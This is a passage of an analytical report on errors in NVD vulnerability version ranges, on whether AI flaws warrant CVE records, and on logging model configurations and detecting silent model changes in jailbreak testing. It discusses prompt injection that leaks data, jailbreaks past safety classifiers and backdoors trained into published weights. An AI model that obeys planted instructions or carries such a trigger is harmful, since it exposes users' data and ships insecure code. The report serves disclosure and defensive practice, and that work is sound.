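| Program and CVE | Listed by NVD | Affected in tests | In common | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| latex2rtf, CVE-2004-2167 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Poppler, CVE-2008-2950 | 34 | 16 | 16 | 47% | 100% |
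| gif2png, CVE-2009-5018 | 36 | 13 | 10 | 28% | 77% |
| libsndfile, CVE-2015-7805 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 100% | 9% |
| OpenJPEG, CVE-2016-7445 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 44% | 100% |
| ImageMagick, CVE-2016-9556 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The random sample included only flaws on which sources disagreed, so these scores do not give an error rate for NVD as a whole. The results also show that agreement between some sources is weak evidence that a version range is right. For libsndfile, an audio library, the CVE summary and several other sources listed the same single version as NVD, and all of them missed ten affected releases. For ImageMagick, an image-processing program, both NVD and the CVE summary listed only 7.0.3.8, but tests found the flaw in 7.0.3.1 to 7.0.3.7 and not in 7.0.3.8. The flaw may also affect versions older than 7.0.3.1, which the researchers did not test.

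Dong and colleagues also tried combining the sources. Counting only the versions listed by most sources reduced overstatement but missed more affected releases. Counting every version listed by any source missed fewer but increased overstatement, and it still left out the 12 affected releases that only testing revealed.

Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring error directly, with a tool that looks for pairs of related lines typical of either the vulnerable code or the fix. It marks a version as affected if a function contains more than half of the vulnerable pairs and less than half of the fix pairs. They ran it on 1,502 C and C++ CVEs and flagged possible inconsistencies in the NVD records for 986 of them (65.65%).

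In all 986 cases, the team's analysts judged the tool's range right and NVD's wrong. They judged both wrong in another 86, which would mean NVD was wrong for 1,072 of the 1,502 CVEs, or 71%. But the analysts triggered the flaw for only 103 CVEs. For 54 they relied on reports from the project's website or from blogs where the flaw was first reported, and for the other 1,345 they read the source code. NVD scored better than the tool on the 54 checked against reports, with an F1 score of 87.6% against 81.6%. The tool led by six points on the 103 where analysts triggered the flaw and by 15 on the 1,345 where they read the code, so its advantage is largest where the evidence is the team's own reading.

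NVD averaged 81.9% precision and 85.8% recall across the 1,502 CVEs. Those averages can be that high even if two thirds of its records are wrong, because a range with one wrong endpoint can still cover most of the right versions. The sample leaves out CVEs whose product names the researchers could not match to a repository, and NVD may do worse on those.

NVD has confirmed some of the corrections that researchers proposed. Qi and colleagues reported 16 wrong version records, and NVD confirmed and updated all of them. Kim and colleagues requested changes to 20, and by October 2025 NVD had updated four. Many errors stay in place. Dong and colleagues sampled 5,000 CVEs on which NVD disagreed with other sources and found that 66.3% of the NVD entries had never changed since their creation. NIST's decision in April 2026 to stop reanalysing every edited record is unlikely to lower that share.

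### Why ranges come out too wide or too narrow

Kim and colleagues sorted the 986 errors by position. One record can have several, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| NVD's range | Usual result | CVEs | Share of the 986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts too early | overstated | 578 | 58.6% |
| Starts too late | understated | 325 | 33.0% |
| Ends too late | overstated | 194 | 19.7% |
| Ends too early | understated | 357 | 36.2% |
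| Is wrong in the middle | mostly overstated | 184 | 18.7% |

The most common error is to record a flaw found in version X as affecting "version X and earlier" without checking which version introduced it. The range then has no lower bound, so a scanner treats every earlier release as affected, much as a reader might assume that a jailbreak of one model works on its whole family. Sometimes the author does this out of caution, preferring to warn too many users rather than too few.

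The National Vulnerability Database listed CVE-2022-36885 as affecting every version up to 1.34.4 of a plugin that connects the Jenkins build server to GitHub. The security company Black Duck traced the code and found that the flaw first appeared in 1.21.0, so the record wrongly included about 51 earlier releases.

A single range can also include releases from older branches that have already been fixed. NVD listed all Linux kernels before 5.17.3 for CVE-2022-29582, a flaw that Black Duck traced to the first test release of 5.10. Kernel developers had also added the fix to older branches, so the range wrongly covers some releases, such as 5.15 releases after 5.15.33. A record that was right when written can become wrong in this way. Kim and colleagues attribute most errors in the middle of a range to developers who fixed older branches after publication.

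Ranges that are too narrow often contain only the version in which someone found the flaw. *VERCATION* (2024), a paper on another tracing tool, gives this as a main reason for NVD's low recall. For instance, a researcher found CVE-2017-14152 in OpenJPEG 2.2.0, and NVD listed only that version, although the real range was wider. An author can also misidentify the first fixed release by one version. According to Black Duck, NVD's range for CVE-2022-2047, a flaw in the Jetty web server, stopped just before 9.4.46 and 10.0.9, but both releases still had the flaw. Jetty's developers confirmed that the fixes came in 9.4.47 and 10.0.10.

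Flaws in copied code are even easier to miss. A program that includes its own copy of LibTIFF can have LibTIFF's flaws under a different name and version number, so the program's users will not find the problem from a record that names only LibTIFF.

CVE-2020-13902 in ImageMagick combines several of these causes. A malformed file could make the program read past the end of a block of memory and crash. An automated testing service reported the flaw in version 7.0.9-27 on 27 February 2020, and NVD's range runs from that version to 7.0.10-17. Black Duck notes that 7.0.10-17 was the newest release when the record's author analysed the flaw. Both ends of the range therefore seem to reflect when people examined the program rather than when the faulty code was added or removed.

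Black Duck lists the affected versions as 7.0.1-0 to 7.0.10-19, plus 6.9.4-0 to 6.9.11-19 on the older branch, which ImageMagick's developers still maintained. If Black Duck is right, NVD's range started too late, ended two releases too early and left out the older branch. But Black Duck sells its version data as an improvement on NVD's, so its account needs checking against ImageMagick's public history.

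The upper limits are fairly easy to check. Black Duck places the fixes in 7.0.10-20 and 6.9.11-20, so the faulty function, BlobToStringInfo, should differ between each of those releases and the one before it. The lower limits are harder to check. The faulty code may have entered in 7.0.1-0 and 6.9.4-0, or those may just be the oldest releases in the repositories that Black Duck searched. A checker should look for the same code in older source archives and run the original test file on the release just before 7.0.9-27. A crash in that release would show that NVD's range starts too late, even if the true starting point remained uncertain.

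### What each error costs

For users, omitting an affected version is usually the worse error. Their scanner reports nothing, so they have no reason to patch, but an attacker can still use the flaw. If a version is wrongly included, they have to investigate and perhaps upgrade unnecessarily. Chen and colleagues also treat omissions as worse, so they report separately how often a tool misses no affected versions.

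That ranking has limits. An organisation that has to investigate dozens of unaffected releases has less time for the affected ones. Anyone who believed NVD's record for CVE-2016-9556 and downgraded from ImageMagick 7.0.3.8 to 7.0.3.7 would have replaced an unaffected release with an affected one.

When a record overstates the affected range, vendors face questions from customers and pressure to repair branches that never had the flaw. If the range is understated, companies that build on the software may not realise that their older branch needs the fix. Getting the range right also takes a lot of work. Dong and colleagues' hand tests come to about 15 releases per person per month, so a vendor with several branches might understandably publish a wide range and tell everyone to upgrade. That is reasonable if upgrading is easy and the record makes clear which releases nobody tested.

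A range that includes too many versions can be as damaging to research as one that includes too few. When Nguyen and Massacci used NVD's original ranges, almost all of Chrome's flaws appeared to date from version 1, and this share did not change over time. With their corrected ranges, the share fell between versions 2 and 12. A study of whether Chrome's developers were still introducing new flaws could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which ranges it used.

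Version errors also affect software trained to detect flaws. Developers usually train these detectors on the code just before a fix and ignore earlier affected versions. Qi and colleagues tested six detectors and found that those trained this way were poor at recognising flaws in their original form. Adding early versions to the training data improved detection, but developers can do this only if they know which early versions had the flaw.

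## Deciding whether the record should name a model, an application or a hosted service

A record must name a product that has versions before it can give a version range. The choice of product was obvious for LibTIFF or Chrome. But if an AI assistant leaks a customer's email, the record could name the assistant, the language model behind it, the software that runs the model, or the whole online service. If it names the wrong one, the warning may never reach the people who can fix the problem.

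### Four questions for a new flaw

The CVE Program's rules were written for software in general, but they contain most of the tests needed to make this choice. Someone with a new AI flaw can work through four questions:

1. Does the flaw allow a security violation? The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that attackers can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". A flaw that does neither may still be serious, but it belongs in an AI flaw report and not in a CVE record.
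2. Which artifact would have to change to fix it? It could be a framework (the software that loads and runs models), an application, a file of weights or a safeguard classifier. The record should name that artifact. If the answer isn't clear, experiments that change one component at a time can help.
3. Do users have their own copy of the artifact, or does only the provider run it? A distributed artifact has versions that users can look up. A hosted one usually has only dates.
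4. Does the same behaviour appear in other models? If several products are vulnerable because they share code, the rules require one identifier for all of them. If they don't share code, each should get its own.

The rules don't specify whether weights count as code. If weights do, a flaw in the weights that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share would get one identifier, and the record would list both names.

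| Case | Security violation | What has to change | Distributed or hosted | Other models | What to name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe loading of a model file | yes, the attacker's code runs | the framework's loader | distributed | any model in that file format | the framework |
| Prompt injection that leaks data | yes, loss of confidentiality | the application's controls | either | most language models | the application |
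| Jailbreak of a hosted chat model | disputed | classifier, system prompt or weights | hosted | often | usually no CVE record |
| Backdoor in published weights | yes, loss of integrity | the weights | distributed | copies, perhaps fine-tunes | the model |

The file-loading case is the easiest to decide, and the record should name the framework that loads the model. Some model file formats can hold instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file, so an attacker can hide malicious code in what looks like an ordinary model. Naming that model would be a mistake, because the attacker could put the same code in any other file of that format. The framework's developers can fix the problem by making the loader reject such instructions, and the record can list the affected framework versions as it would for any other software.

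For prompt injection, the record should usually name the application. Developers may never be able to stop a language model from sometimes following planted instructions, but they can limit what the model can read and where it can send data. Under the CVE rules, when several products rely on another product's functionality and there is a secure way to use it, each vulnerable product gets its own identifier. If there is no secure way, a single identifier covers them all. CVE Numbering Authorities that are unsure should assign separate identifiers, which also favours naming applications.

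The general tendency to follow planted instructions belongs in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of weakness. Its entry covering prompt injection dates from 2024, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024). A CVE record can cite a CWE entry to show the type of flaw while naming only one application.

A jailbreak of a hosted chat model is the hardest case. If the model only writes something its developer prohibits, nobody has stolen data or broken into a computer. The jailbreak might still violate a "security policy", if that term includes rules about what a model may say. Another rule, which the CVE Program clarified in August 2026, makes a record less likely. CNAs should not treat a way past "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability.

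A safeguard classifier that blocks 99% of attempts fits the description of imperfect detection fairly well, so the Amazon researchers' technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards probably would not have qualified. A programming error that let some requests skip the classifier might qualify, because the developer could fix that specific error.

In the last case, someone has trained a hidden behaviour into published weights, such as producing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Changing the framework or the application would leave the backdoor in place, so the record has to name the model and identify the file. Under the rules, CNAs may treat a product modified to become malicious as a vulnerability, but must not do so for general-purpose malicious code. A tampered copy of a respected model falls under the first rule, while a model built to be malicious from the start is less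 likely to qualify.

### The dispute over records for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case against naming models. NVIDIA, which publishes both models and AI frameworks, sorts most proposed model CVEs into flaws in the surrounding software, supply chain problems such as tampered weights, and statistical behaviour that all models share. It thinks only the software flaws clearly belong in CVE records.

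NVIDIA compares attacks on models with blind SQL injection, in which an attacker uses crafted queries to extract a database's contents one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that let the queries through. NVIDIA applies the same reasoning to copying a model by querying it, recovering its training data and jailbreaking it. It holds the application responsible for controlling access, watching for hostile queries and filtering outputs.

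NVIDIA proposes two tests for a model-level record. The first is whether the model failed at its intended inference function (producing outputs from inputs) in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the issue is unique to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases. Its one exception is deliberate poisoning of training data, which can leave a reproducible backdoor in a particular set of weights. Even then, it often prefers supply chain checks to a CVE record.

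The uniqueness test is a good one because nearly every language model can be jailbroken somehow. A record that listed all of those models wouldn't help users decide what to do, since they would have no unaffected model to switch to and a scanner would flag every AI product they owned.

The inference test is much weaker, because a program with a missing length check also runs its code exactly as written, yet it is vulnerable because the result violates a security policy. The database comparison doesn't suit jailbreaks either. Chat model developers, unlike database vendors, train their products to refuse dangerous questions, so a jailbroken model has failed at something its developer intended. NVIDIA also describes CVEs as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but under the CVE rules, CNAs are to assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available.

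NVIDIA's exception is too narrow for models with open weights. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in March and later discovers that a training mistake makes the model obey instructions hidden in documents 60% of the time. In April the developer publishes corrected weights that reduce the rate to 3%. The developer can't remotely update the copies of the March weights that people have already downloaded.

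A record naming the framework would be wrong, because the framework works. Writing separate records for every application built on the March weights would take a long time and leave out private applications. A single record naming the March release would identify the file users need to replace, and would ideally include a checksum so that they can recognise the file under another name. This record would meet NVIDIA's uniqueness test even though nobody poisoned the model deliberately, and users need the same warning whether the cause was an attack or a mistake.

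A scanner can use such a record only if the company's inventory lists model files, and somebody still has to choose the threshold at which 3% counts as unaffected. These limits are reasons to write the record carefully. The CVE rules already forbid CNAs from refusing an identifier solely because the technology is AI. If a CNA can't decide after a reasonable effort, the rules tell it to lean towards assigning an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the issue under a common name.

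There is little precedent for this choice. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that, as of September 2022, its contributors knew of only one entry in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) about a vulnerability in a machine-learning model. In that case, an attacker could copy the spam filter in Proofpoint Email Protection by querying it, then use the copy to work out how to get messages past the original. The model was part of a commercial product, so the case offers limited support for naming a model alone.

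Zafran's *No CVE No Problem* argues that the lack of common identifiers for AI flaws slows fixes because researchers describe the same problem in different ways. Zafran is a security vendor with an interest in the subject, but the point is reasonable. It supports having a shared identifier, though not necessarily a CVE.

### What developers agree to record

The developer often makes the first decision. OpenAI (2025), a CNA for its own products, published its assignment policy on 20 November 2025. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour or content from this policy and handles them through separate safety channels. It will generally assign identifiers for security flaws in software it distributes, but generally won't reserve them for server-side issues.

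The flaw must also be exploitable and important. OpenAI excludes misconfigurations and fixes that only add another layer of defence. Its policy also covers only flaws found outside its standard internal security processes. A flaw in a coding tool that customers install could therefore get a CVE record, while an equally serious leak in ChatGPT's servers probably wouldn't.

This policy is sensible if CVE records are meant to tell users to install an update, but it is less helpful to a customer who wants to know whether a hosted service exposed their data last month. Microsoft and Google have chosen to publish some records for such customers. The CVE Board (2024) discussed Google's plan for "No Action CVEs", which describe cloud vulnerabilities that require no action from users. Google's plan was modelled on a Microsoft initiative from June 2024.

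The CVE rules give some support to both approaches. CNAs should disclose a vulnerability and assign it an identifier if it could cause significant harm or requires action from others. A serious server-side leak could meet the harm condition even if the provider has already fixed it. The rules also forbid CNAs from refusing to assign an identifier solely because the vulnerability involves cloud technology. At a workshop on the 2024 version, the CVE Program (2024) described this change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" OpenAI has room to comply with these rules because it qualifies its position with "generally."

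A researcher who disagrees with a developer's refusal to assign an identifier can appeal. If the flaw is already public, a policy that rules out an identifier in advance has the same effect as a refusal, so the decision passes to a Root. Researchers can't start with whichever CNA seems most likely to assign one. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, may assign identifiers for other companies' software only if no other CNA covers it, so a flaw in an OpenAI product would go to OpenAI first.

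Many AI companies haven't stated a position. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Model providers were the most likely to do so, while many companies that build applications had generic policies that didn't address AI security.

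The study found that vendors most consistently declared vulnerabilities in AI systems to be in scope (91%) and most commonly declared issues related to AI features to be out of scope (50%). These figures describe which reports vendors accept, but a vendor may accept a report, and even pay for it, without publishing a CVE record.

### The missing playbook

The CVE Program set up an AI Working Group in August 2024 to decide how its system should handle AI. That December, a member of the CVE Board warned that outside organisations might define the scope of AI records if the Program didn't do so soon. By then the group had 30 members and had prepared a survey on what was "CVE-able" in AI.

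The working group then began a playbook for deciding when AI flaws should get identifiers, and presented a draft to the CVE Board on 1 October 2025 (CVE Board, 2025). The draft covered problems such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position, though "most" leaves room for model-level records.

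The Board hadn't decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and there is no sign that it has done either. The CVE Program's more recent AI work focuses instead on vulnerabilities that AI finds. *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July 2026* (2026) describes a forum on using AI to discover vulnerabilities, for which more than 700 people registered. A CVE Program pilot that would make frontier AI companies CNAs has the same focus.

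CNAs therefore still have to apply the general rules, and they can disagree about what those rules mean. The CVE Board (2026) discussed one such disagreement in January, without saying whether it involved AI. A vendor's CNA didn't consider a reported issue a vulnerability, but another CNA took up the researcher's case and eventually published a record. Some Board members said it can be unclear what counts as a vulnerability when the guidance doesn't clearly cover the situation. The same problem arises when CNAs have to decide whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability.

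### Services that nobody can install

When a CVE record covers only fully hosted services, the CNA must add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". The CNA must not use the tag if the flaw also affects a product that customers run themselves. The record for a flaw in both a cloud chatbot and its downloadable version would therefore not have the tag, even though users can't update the cloud version.

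Microsoft's record for CVE-2025-32711 has the tag. It describes "Ai command injection" in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's documents and email. The flaw let an attacker obtain information over a network. The full record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), has only a hyphen in the version field and lists the status as "affected".

The matching procedure described earlier matches this entry only to a version whose name is also a hyphen, because the entry has no upper limit. The record has no defaultStatus, so any other version gets the result "unknown". The separate CPE block starts a range at the hyphen and gives no end, so a scanner that treats the hyphen as the earliest possible version would flag Copilot indefinitely. NVD puts the hyphen in the CPE name itself, where it means that a version number doesn't apply.

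Microsoft had already fully mitigated the flaw when it published the record, according to its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The advisory adds that users didn't need to do anything and that the record was published for transparency. In the notation used so far, R contains Copilot without a date, while T contains Copilot as it ran until some point before 11 June 2025. The record is therefore overstated if read as a description of the service on that day.

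This ambiguity can lead other databases to give bad advice. Appsecure lists "All versions prior to vendor patch" as vulnerable and tells organisations to apply Microsoft's patches immediately, but customers can't install a patch for this service.

The record would have been more useful if Microsoft had stated in the description when the flaw appeared and when the mitigation was complete, because customers could then have checked their logs for that period. The record shows that Microsoft reserved the identifier on 9 April 2025, which suggests that it knew of the problem by then, but there are no dates for when the exposure began or ended.

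The record also leaves out which language model Copilot was using, what instructions it had and which component Microsoft changed. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and treated its effects as extending beyond the vulnerable component, while NVD scored it at 7.5 and treated them as confined to that component. According to Intruder, another Copilot record, for a flaw that could redirect users to an untrusted site, has the same tag and the same hyphen in NVD's product name.

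### Counting AI flaws in the CVE list

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, presented at the AISec workshop, Maugeri (2025) tried to measure how many CVE records concern AI. Maugeri built an "actor-critic" system, in which one AI agent proposes a classification and another reviews it, to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories. The system then matched the records it labelled "Adversarial AI" to a list of attack types published by NIST.

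| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI Supply Chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| Non-AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |

The numbers in the last column are the rounded shares multiplied by 128,000. About two thirds of the AI-related records concerned traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, such as the file-loading flaw described above. The rest involved attacks specific to AI, and efforts to disclose these have grown mainly since 2024.

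A low rate of classification errors could distort the Adversarial AI count because the category has so few records. If the system wrongly placed one in 200 of the non-AI records there, it would add about 630 false entries, nearly as many as the category contains. The split between AI and non-AI records is less sensitive to such errors, but it also depends on what the CNAs wrote. A record that never mentions a language model is easy to miss. Microsoft classified the Copilot flaw under a general CWE entry for injection, so a search for the prompt injection entry wouldn't find it.

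Maugeri found that some of NIST's attack types were underrepresented and called for more detailed records. The study also recommends reading the full advisories and other sources that the records link to. That would help with vague descriptions, but it can't reveal flaws that never got a record. Under policies like OpenAI's, these unrecorded flaws include most jailbreaks and many server-side leaks, so the 0.52% figure is a poor guide to how often AI systems have such flaws.

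## Establishing which model and settings were tested

Most jailbreaks never get a CVE record, so the tester's notes are often the only evidence of which system had the flaw. The provider may change or withdraw that system within weeks, and then nobody can confirm what was running. Testers therefore have to record the configuration as they work and check whether it changed during the test.

### What to log with each test

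The simplest method is to save every raw request and response, then add any details missing from them. The example entries below come from an invented test through an API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model.

| Item | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model identifier | examplemodel-latest | an alias can point to a different snapshot tomorrow |
| Returned model identifier | examplemodel-2026-08-14 | it may reveal which snapshot answered |
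| Time | 3 September 2026, 14:07 UTC | the provider may change the system later that day |
| Region | western Europe | a provider may release a change in one region first |
| Account and service tier | paid account, standard speed | approved customers may have looser safeguards |
| Access route | the provider's own API | a chat site or reseller may add instructions or filters |
| Message history | full text, saved | earlier messages affect later answers |
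| System prompt | full text, saved | it can turn an answer into a refusal |
| Tools | web search on | tools can bring outside text into the conversation |
| Sampling settings | temperature 0.7 | randomness affects how often a prompt succeeds |
| Reasoning effort | high requested, high returned | it controls how much the model works through before answering |
| Fallback | none reported | a different model may have written the answer |

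Someone testing through a chat site can't see several of these settings. They should write "unknown" for each one, because a reader may take a blank to mean that the default applied.

Testers who run downloaded weights should also record the file's hash, the quantization, and the name and version of the serving software. The hash is a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. Quantization is the reduced numerical precision, if any, at which the software stores the weights. If another company hosts the weights, the tester can't compute the hash and has to rely on what the host discloses.

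The requested and returned model identifiers both matter because a host can serve a different model under an old name. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). A tester who logged only the requested name would have attributed the 14B model's answers to the 7B model.

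"GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock" is also too vague. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists `openai.gpt-6-astra` for an endpoint available only in Oregon. On a second endpoint, the prefix "us." allows routing across US regions and "global." allows routing worldwide. The service tier can change even if the customer's code stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests tagged "priority" now use Fast mode, which for GPT-5.6 Sol is up to 2.5 times faster than standard processing. This may not affect the answers, but a tester who later finds a difference will want to know about the switch.

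Returned settings aren't always reliable. The reseller APIYI sent GPT-6 Astra three requests at the "max" reasoning level on each of three routes, and all came back labelled "xhigh". On the two official routes the model still did more reasoning at "max" than at "xhigh", so the label was probably wrong and the setting probably worked. The third route showed no difference, and it also accepted a temperature setting and ignored it, while the official routes returned an error. These are a few requests by a company that sells access, but they are a good reason to log token counts as well as labels. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models read and write.)

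### What providers promise about model names

| Identifier | What it is | What the provider has said or done |
|---|---|---|
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | alias | Anthropic points it to the latest dated snapshot of that version |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | snapshot | Anthropic keeps the weights fixed |
| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | snapshot | Anthropic keeps the weights fixed, although the name has no date |
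| `gpt-6-astra` | unclear | OpenAI lists no other identifier for the model |
| `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` | unclear | OpenAI called it a snapshot, and shut it down in August 2026 |
| `gemini-flash-latest` | alias | Google moved it to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 |

Model names don't reliably show whether they refer to a snapshot. `claude-sonnet-4-5` and `claude-sonnet-4-6` have the same format, but only the second is a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation and releases any updated model under a new identifier.

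Anthropic promises not to change "the weights or configuration" behind an identifier, but this doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, which it reserves the right to change. It says that updates to these occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, but some have had larger effects. For instance, a tester working on biology prompts could have seen very different results before and after Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026.

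Anthropic promised in *The next generation of Claude Models* (2025) that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform. This helps establish which weights were tested, but platforms can still route requests differently. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5, AWS and Google Cloud have offered both regional endpoints and global ones that choose a location for each request.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version of the model", but lists only the undated `gpt-6-astra`. For older models, OpenAI offered both an undated alias and dated snapshots, such as `gpt-4o` and `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. Until OpenAI says whether `gpt-6-astra` is an alias or a snapshot, testers should assume that the model behind that name could change.

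Even a fixed identifier works only while the provider runs the model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` and `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` were shut down on 10 August 2026 after three months' notice, with GPT-5.5 recommended instead. Nobody can now repeat a test of either model through OpenAI's API, so any finding had to be confirmed before that date. In a post titled *Feature Request*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum had asked for a dated snapshot of a similar model, `gpt-5-chat-latest`. The user didn't mind if OpenAI kept the model's built-in instructions secret, as long as the behaviour behind published results stayed the same.

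Google Cloud's *model versions* says that an auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable model. According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), which keeps a copy of Google's changelog, `gemini-flash-latest` began pointing to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026. If one person reported a jailbreak of `gemini-flash-latest` on 18 May and another failed to reproduce it on 20 May, they tested different models, so both could be right.

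### Referential stability

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give a precise definition of what a good identifier should do. Let r(i; c) be the configuration that someone reaches by using identifier i in circumstances c, such as a particular time, region and account. The identifier is stable over a context C, a set of such circumstances, if there is one configuration s for which

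r(i; c) = s for every c in C

Whether an identifier is stable therefore depends on the context as well as the name. Assuming nothing else changed, `gemini-flash-latest` was stable over the week before 19 May 2026 but not over the whole month. An identifier might also be stable for customers in one country but not worldwide.

Git, the software that most projects use to store their code's history, has several kinds of names for commits, some more stable than others. A branch name moves whenever someone adds a commit to the branch. Developers intend a tag to stay in place, but they can move or delete it. A hash always refers to the same commit because Git computes it from the commit's contents. A model alias is like a branch name. A provider's snapshot is like a tag, because customers have only the provider's word that it won't move.

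Ristea and Mavroudis call a security claim "bound" if its identifier is stable over the context in which people will use the claim and still leads to some configuration. An unbound claim may be true of the tested system, but nobody else can find that system from the name. A second tester who can't reproduce an unbound claim can't tell whether the first tester was wrong, the two used different methods, or the provider changed the system.

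An auditor who tests a model before release has a similar problem, because the provider may change the safeguards before the public gets access. A customer also has this problem if they read a safety test of a model on one cloud service but use the model on another.

### OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

To help users check for changes, OpenAI's older Chat Completions API can return a `system_fingerprint` field, which is supposed to identify the backend configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field was stable.

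Researchers sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026, in batches of 100 requests. They set the temperature to 0 and fixed the seed, a number that makes random choices more repeatable. All requests came from one US account and one IP address. They collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each name.

| Model name | Kind of name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
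|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | dated snapshot | 18.8% | 37 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | dated snapshot | 14.8% | 77 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | dated snapshot | 10.2% | 129 |
| `gpt-4o` | alias | 10.4% | 137 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | dated snapshot | 8.4% | 163 |
| `gpt-4.1` | alias | 7.2% | 223 |

Fingerprints were far from stable for every model name, including the four dated snapshots. Even for `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, the steadiest, two requests picked at random from the two months would have had different fingerprints at least 81% of the time. Testers should therefore expect the fingerprint to differ between a jailbreak test and a later retest, even if nothing important has changed.

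A new fingerprint shows that something in the backend is different, but not that OpenAI changed the weights or that the model would answer differently. OpenAI runs its models on many machines and may update them at different times, so a fingerprint could change because a request reached another machine or a newer version of the serving software. OpenAI hasn't publicly documented exactly what the field covers.

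`gpt-4o` and `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` shared 121 fingerprint values, 94% of the snapshot's total, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to that snapshot. The May and November snapshots of GPT-4o shared no values with any other name. A tester could therefore use a large set of fingerprints to check which snapshot an alias points to, though a single fingerprint is weak evidence. This may not be possible for much longer, because OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint field and left it out of its newer Responses API.

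### How an outsider can test for a change

A tester without useful labels from the provider can compare the model's outputs at two times. Because even an unchanged model can vary its answers, the tester has to compare two collections of them, which statisticians call a two-sample test:

1. Choose the prompts and fix all the settings.
2. Collect a reference sample, either from downloaded weights or from the same service at an earlier date.
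3. Collect a second sample from the service as it is now.
4. Compute a statistic that measures how far apart the two samples are.
5. Mix the answers together, split them at random into two groups, and compute the statistic again. Repeat this many times.
6. Find the share of random splits with a statistic at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value. If it falls below a chosen level α, conclude that the two distributions differ.

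The level α is also the false-alarm rate when nothing has changed. With α at 5%, a tester who ran the comparison every hour on an unchanged service would get about 1.2 false alarms a day. Checking many features of the text at once also raises the number of false alarms. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, and describes a standard correction of dividing α by the number of tests.

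### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this approach to test whether hosting companies were serving the models they advertised. In its main simulations, models continued 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, producing an average of 10 answers per passage, each up to 50 tokens long.

Their statistic relies on how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If k(y, y′) is the number of matching positions, the distance between samples P and Q is

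(average k within P) + (average k within Q) − 2 × (average k between P and Q)

Suppose pairs of answers match in 12 positions on average within each sample, but in only 9 when the two answers come from different samples. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both samples came from the same model, all three averages would be close to 12 and the distance close to 0. Gao and colleagues normalise their published distances, so theirs are much smaller.

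With α at 5%, the median detection rate was 77.4% across several kinds of change, including lower precision and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text). The test often failed to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, a mild form of quantization. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after one pass through 1,000 training examples. It almost always detected a swap to an entirely different model, but detected swaps between some closely related Llama models only about 75% of the time.

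In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged the 11 that differed from both. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so fewer than one false alarm would be expected among 31 unmodified endpoints. All four of Perplexity's endpoints were flagged, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

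Each audit cost less than $1. Coding and instruction prompts exposed more differences than Wikipedia passages. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, though the researchers say they didn't share the work with any of the companies before publication. The 2024 results are too old to describe what these companies serve now, but the method still works for anyone who has the reference weights.

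### Comparing the probabilities of one token

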